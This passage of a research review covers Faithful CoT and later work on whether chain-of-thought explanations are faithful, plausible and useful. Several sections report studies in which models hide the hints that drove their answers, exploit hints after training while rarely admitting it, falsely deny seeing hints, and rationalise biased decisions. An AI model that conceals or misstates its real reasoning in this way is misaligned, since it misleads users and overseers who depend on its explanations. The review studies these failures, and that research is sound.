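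The authors rechecked the chains marked incorrect in the three lowest-scoring datasets and found that the annotators had been wrong about 8.3% of them for StrategyQA, 41.7% for Date Understanding and 100% for CLUTRR. Some annotators of the date problems thought the code misused a Python library when it did not, and others objected that there was a better way to get the answer. The objections to the CLUTRR chains came from ambiguity in the dataset, since the grandmother of someone's child may be that person's mother or mother-in-law.

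Most of the StrategyQA complaints were justified. The model correctly answered yes when asked whether Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's success, but its reasoning chain includes the claim that "Pakistan includes Pakistan, Afghanistan, and India". Because there are only two possible answers, a bad chain will often lead to the right one.

Lyu and colleagues present this as an evaluation of plausibility. It cannot measure faithfulness because the annotators saw only the finished chain, not how the model came to write it. The annotators could have marked the program about the job candidate as fully correct. Conversely, they were right to reject the Karachi chain, even though the solver derived its answer from it.

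The study is also a limited test of plausibility. It left out chains with wrong answers, so it cannot show how often a convincing chain leads people to accept a mistake, which is the danger that motivated the work. The annotators could program, so the study also does not show whether the comments help people who cannot program.

### When a faithful chain is wrong

Callison-Burch and his co-authors reply to examples like Karachi that interpretability is not the same as correctness. Their method is meant to reveal the reasoning behind wrong answers as well as right ones. This fits the principle they endorse in the survey that an explanation method should also account for a model's errors.

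Other papers use "faithful" more strictly. *Logic-LM* (2023), which similarly combines a language model with a solver, guarantees faithfulness only "as long as the problem formulation is correct". *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) counts a planning program as faithful only if it runs and represents the task correctly. By either standard, a bad translation makes the result unfaithful, whereas Lyu and colleagues would treat it as a faithful explanation of a mistake.

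Such an explanation is useful if someone can find the mistake and fix it. Callison-Burch and his coauthors argue that even a user who cannot program could correct many of the GSM8K errors, because the most common cause was a wrong subquestion, which the user could edit or delete. They leave testing this to future work. The solver can run a corrected line of code directly, but a corrected comment has no effect until the model rewrites the code, and the new code may not follow the comment.

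The program about the job candidate has no visible mistake to correct. To find the bias, the employer would have to submit the same application under a man's name and compare the two programs.

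## How did the authors and other researchers build on or dispute the work?

After the Faithful CoT paper, the group turned from whether explanations are faithful to whether they are useful. Lyu's 2024 thesis brings together three studies of this question, all coauthored by Callison-Burch. The studies examine whether explanations can show how much confidence an answer deserves, help a model correct its own mistakes, and keep it from learning misleading patterns in its training data.

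### Are explanations useful?

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. To estimate confidence, Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*, had a model answer each question 40 times and measured how far the answers agreed. They compared three measures:

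agreement = p₁

first-second distance = p₁ − p₂

entropy-based consistency = 1 + (Σ pᵢ log pᵢ) / log m

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of the most common and second most common answers, pᵢ is the share of answer i, and m is the number of different answers. If the answers split evenly among four options, agreement gives a confidence of 25% and the other two measures give 0. The researchers think 0 better reflects the model's uncertainty, although a random guess among four options would be right a quarter of the time.

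They scored each measure with the Brier score, the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and a model that always reports 50% confidence gets 0.25. The tests covered eight models and nine of the ten Faithful CoT datasets, leaving out AQuA. With GPT-4, the three measures scored between 0.114 and 0.119. GPT-4's own stated confidence scored 0.154 when it used words such as "likely" and 0.181 when it gave a percentage.

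Prompting for any kind of explanation improved the Brier score for every model except the smallest, LLaMA-7B. Codex, GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and one version of Mistral-7B scored best with Faithful CoT, and most of the other models scored best with standard CoT. Standard CoT does not guarantee faithfulness, so an explanation evidently need not be faithful to improve calibration. The thesis attributes the difference between the two groups of models to instruction tuning, extra training that teaches a model to follow instructions. Only one pair of models, Mistral-7B with and without this training, tests the idea directly, and OpenAI has not disclosed whether Codex had it.

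The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration. A model that is right half the time, always with 50% confidence, scores 0.25, while one that is right 90% of the time, always with 90% confidence, scores 0.09, though both are perfectly calibrated. Some of the benefit of explanations may therefore come from the gain in accuracy already seen in the Faithful CoT experiments. Codex's results on ASDiv are better evidence of an effect on calibration itself. Codex was overconfident with answer-only prompting, slightly underconfident with standard CoT and close to calibrated with Faithful CoT, even though the two CoT methods had almost the same accuracy there under greedy decoding.

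The self-correction study is modeled on the way programmers find faults in their code by explaining it line by line to a rubber duck. In the thesis's example, a tow truck pulls 10 cars on each of the first 3 days of a week and 4 fewer on each of the remaining 4 days. The model treats "4 fewer cars" as 4 cars and answers 46 instead of 54. The mistake is plain in the reasoning chain but could not be found from the answer alone.

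Lyu and coauthors had Codex, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 evaluate their own GSM8K answers, criticise them, propose corrections and answer again. This process barely changed accuracy with any type of explanation and lowered it with answer-only prompting. To find the weakest step, the researchers took 159 questions that Codex had got wrong with all four prompting methods. Codex labelled its answer wrong in only 20–40% of cases. When told that the answer was wrong, it produced a reasonable criticism in 15–18% of cases. When the researchers supplied the criticism, 54–62% of its corrections were acceptable.

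A model can miss a mistake that is easy to see in the reasoning chain. This doesn't undermine the suggestion that people could correct Faithful CoT programs, since people might be better at finding the mistakes. Codex also reached the right answer in this study only about half the time even when the researchers gave it the correct edits. Correcting Faithful CoT programs would avoid this source of failure because a solver can run the corrected code.

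Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023) studied explanations as training material in *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*. A spurious cue is a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but has nothing to do with why that answer is right. For example, if every offensive post in the data mentions a username and no harmless post does, a model may learn to flag usernames.

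The researchers built training sets of 1,000 examples in which a cue perfectly predicted the answer. The cues were the length of the text, a verb in the present tense, a plural noun, and membership in a group of texts that another program had classified as similar. They trained one copy of GPT-3 to give only the answer and another to write an explanation first, using explanations written by people. Then they tested both on 500 ordinary examples, where the cue no longer reliably predicted the answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged across the four cues.

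| Task | Answer only, no cue in training | Answer only, cue in training | Explanation first, no cue in training | Explanation first, cue in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the more sensible sentence (ComVE) | 97.0 | 91.9 | 95.6 | 91.7 |
| Checking a factual claim (CREAK) | 84.2 | 69.1 | 85.0 | 79.1 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another (e-SNLI) | 91.6 | 71.4 | 89.2 | 84.4 |
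| Detecting offensive posts (SBIC) | 79.0 | 67.9 | 75.0 | 70.4 |

On e-SNLI, the cues lowered accuracy by about 20 points for the answer-only model and about 5 for the explaining model. Explanations helped only slightly on ComVE, and without a cue they reduced accuracy on three of the four tasks. When the researchers varied the strength of one cue on e-SNLI, explanations helped only when the cue's correlation with the answer exceeded 0.8.

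The gain does not show that the explanations were faithful, and Ludan and colleagues say in a footnote that they make no such claim. In a further test, they shuffled the explanations among training examples with the same answer, so that each one was irrelevant to its text. Accuracy on CREAK and e-SNLI still rose by an average of 2.85 points over answer-only training, compared with 10.25 for correctly matched explanations. They suggest that even irrelevant explanations might distract the model from the cue, but they did not test this.

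Lyu concludes that the evidence is mixed on whether faithfulness makes explanations more useful. Faithful CoT improved calibration for some models but not others, and had no consistent advantage in self-correction.

### Giving more of the logic to solvers

*Logic-LM*, published by Pan and colleagues in 2023, has the same basic design as Faithful CoT. Its introduction cites the Faithful CoT paper for the finding that a model's conclusion does not always follow from its reasoning chain.

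The main difference is that the language model in *Logic-LM* describes the problem and leaves the steps to the solver, whereas the Python programs it writes in Faithful CoT set out the steps of a calculation. For a puzzle about five books on a shelf, the *Logic-LM* model records that each book has a position from 1 to 5 and that the blue book's number is higher than the yellow book's. The solver then searches for an arrangement that fits. Pan and colleagues argue that this suits logic puzzles better, because solving them often involves trying out hypotheses and eliminating cases, which is hard to write as a sequence of commands. However, the reader sees the premises but not how the solver gets from them to the answer. The planning programs in Faithful CoT have the same limitation, since the model states only the goal.

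*Logic-LM* also returns the solver's error messages to the language model so it can repair its translation. This catches programs that fail to run, but it would not catch the program about Martin's breakfasts, which runs without error. On five datasets of logic problems, the system improved accuracy by an average of 39.2% over answer-only prompting and 18.4% over standard CoT. These results are for models from 2023 or earlier, so they do not show how much a solver would help current models.

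The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) objects to Faithful CoT on the grounds that programs represent "non-linear" reasoning poorly and so may fail on complex logic problems. Pan and colleagues made almost the same argument against earlier systems that write Python. The objection applies less well to the parts of Faithful CoT that use Datalog and PDDL, where the solver also does the searching.

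Cheng and colleagues object more broadly that any system that translates text for a solver can lose information in the translation. Suppose a text says that a person who reads a book gains knowledge, and that Harry read *Walden*. Any reader would conclude that Harry gained knowledge. But the solver returns "uncertain" if the translation leaves out two facts that the text never states, that Harry is a person and that *Walden* is a book.

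Faithful CoT partly addresses this objection, because its prompts let the model add outside knowledge, as it did with the density of a pear. But the model can still leave out a fact that the solver needs. The program then still faithfully explains the answer "uncertain", so the objection concerns accuracy more than faithfulness.

Some later systems reduce the solver's role or do without it. According to Cheng and colleagues, SymbCoT has the language model translate the problem into symbols, apply the rules of logic itself, and then check the result. LogiPT trains a language model to imitate a solver's reasoning. Both produce what looks like a formal derivation, but they lack Faithful CoT's guarantee because a language model writes the conclusion.

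### Testing ordinary chains of thought

Other researchers have left the reasoning in ordinary language and tested whether it is faithful. One method is to plant a hint in the question and check whether the chain of thought mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, credits this method to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who added biasing features to prompts for BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. For instance, they attributed an answer to an authority or arranged the worked examples so that the position of the right answer followed a pattern. These features influenced the models' answers, but the chains of thought did not mention them. Lyu's thesis cites the same experiments as evidence that models give plausible reasons for predictions based on gender and racial biases.

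A solver would not prevent this. The invented program that rejects the job candidate would fail a hint test if the hint were the candidate's sex.

Another method is to alter the chain of thought and see whether the answer changes. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' chains short or inserted mistakes. If the model still gives the same answer, it probably did not rely on the chain. The researchers found that reliance varied considerably between tasks and was not strongly correlated with how much the chain improved accuracy. This is further reason to doubt that faithfulness and accuracy generally rise together.

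Models relied most on their chains of thought on AQuA and the logic dataset LogiQA. Lanham and colleagues suggest that the models could not do these tasks well without a chain. Lyu's thesis also cites their finding that larger, more capable models are more likely to write unfaithful explanations. Both results fit the earlier point about answer-first programs, which require a model that can answer unaided.

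Faithful CoT does well on this second kind of test by design. Models' answers can also be made to depend more on reasoning written in ordinary text. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) adapted the tests of Lanham and colleagues and found that models that first split the question into subquestions changed their answers much more often when their reasoning was corrupted. Faithful CoT also uses subquestions, so this part of its format may be useful even where no solver is available.

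Newer studies test reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering. According to Young's summary, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The chains that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so greater length did not indicate a more faithful explanation. In a related experiment, training made models exploit hints more often, but they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

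Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and the same six types of hint. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Developer and training method predicted this rate better than model size did. Across hint types, the rate was lowest for hints that appealed to consistency, at 35.5%.

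The rates depend partly on what researchers count as an acknowledgment. Young had earlier found that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart. Such variation makes small differences between models hard to interpret, though it could not account for a range of 50 points.

A keyword search also found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' private reasoning but only 28.6% of the answers shown to users. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it in the answer. A simpler possibility is that the answers are shorter and leave out much of the reasoning. A keyword match is weak evidence of an acknowledgment, because the text can mention a hint without stating that it made a difference.

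### Is an incomplete explanation unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, dispute the conclusions that others draw from hint tests. The title is a reply to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025) by Barez and colleagues, who accept that chains of thought are useful but warn against relying on them without further checks. Zaman and Srivastava argue that a written explanation must compress a very large computation, so it will leave things out. A chain that omits the hint may be incomplete but still report other reasons accurately.

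They first ran a hint test on three small models, using hints such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". By the usual standard, at least 80% of the reasoning chains were unfaithful. They then applied two other tests to the chains that had failed. In one, they replaced the chain with three dots and counted it as faithful if the answer changed. More than 20% of the chains passed in many of the settings, and 60% passed in one. In the other, they made the model unlearn individual reasoning steps and checked whether its answer changed without the chain. For one of the models, at least half of the chains that they could test this way passed.

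The disagreement is partly about what the tests measure. The program that rejects the job candidate would pass the three-dots test, because there is no answer without the program, but it would still hide the reason for the rejection. Passing the test shows that the chain influenced the answer, but not that the chain contains everything a reader needs to know.

Zaman and Srivastava also generated 128 chains for each question and estimated the probability that at least one of *k* chains would mention the hint:

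faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), averaged over questions

Here n is the number of chains that ended in the hinted answer, c is how many of those mentioned the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k chains from n. For the professor hint, one model reached almost 0.9 with 16 chains, while the other two stayed below 0.5. For hints hidden in the question's formatting or metadata, extra chains made little difference.

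The authors take the rise as a sign that many single chains are merely incomplete. But if a model ever mentions the hint, sampling more chains raises the chance of finding at least one mention. A user normally reads only one chain, so a reason that might have appeared in another is of little help. The argument also does not cover false denials. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases from earlier research in which a reasoning model wrote that it saw no hints in the question, although a hint had demonstrably affected its answer.

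Zaman and Srivastava have stronger evidence for a narrower claim, that a hint can affect the answer through the chain of thought even when the chain never mentions it. They showed this with a causal analysis. Such a chain is part of how the model reached its answer, not just a justification added afterwards. They do not claim that all chains of thought are faithful, only that a missing hint does not prove a chain unfaithful.

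### Direct responses to the group's work

These papers contain little direct criticism of the group's work, and most of it is only a sentence or two long. Young describes Faithful CoT as "achieving verifiable faithfulness by construction" but says it does not extend to open-ended reasoning, which cannot feasibly be translated into symbols. Lyu had already raised this limitation in the thesis, asking whether the method could be adapted to common-sense questions or writing poems. Young's description is more favorable than the authors' own because it does not mention that the Translation stage remains opaque.

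Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues cite the group once in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024), apparently for the survey. They use it with two other sources to support a doubt about neural module networks that the survey also raises, so they are endorsing the group's work.

The position paper's main argument counts more heavily against methods like Faithful CoT, though the paper does not discuss Faithful CoT itself. Madsen and colleagues contend that researchers have repeatedly called a model interpretable when only part of it was, and that the theoretical arguments for faithfulness "failed to capture the whole model". They also write that there is no known way to make a model's explanations of itself faithful. Faithful CoT is an exception only for the solver's part of the work, as Lyu and colleagues acknowledge. Madsen and colleagues recommend that anyone who chooses a model for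 its built-in interpretability still measure whether its explanations are faithful.
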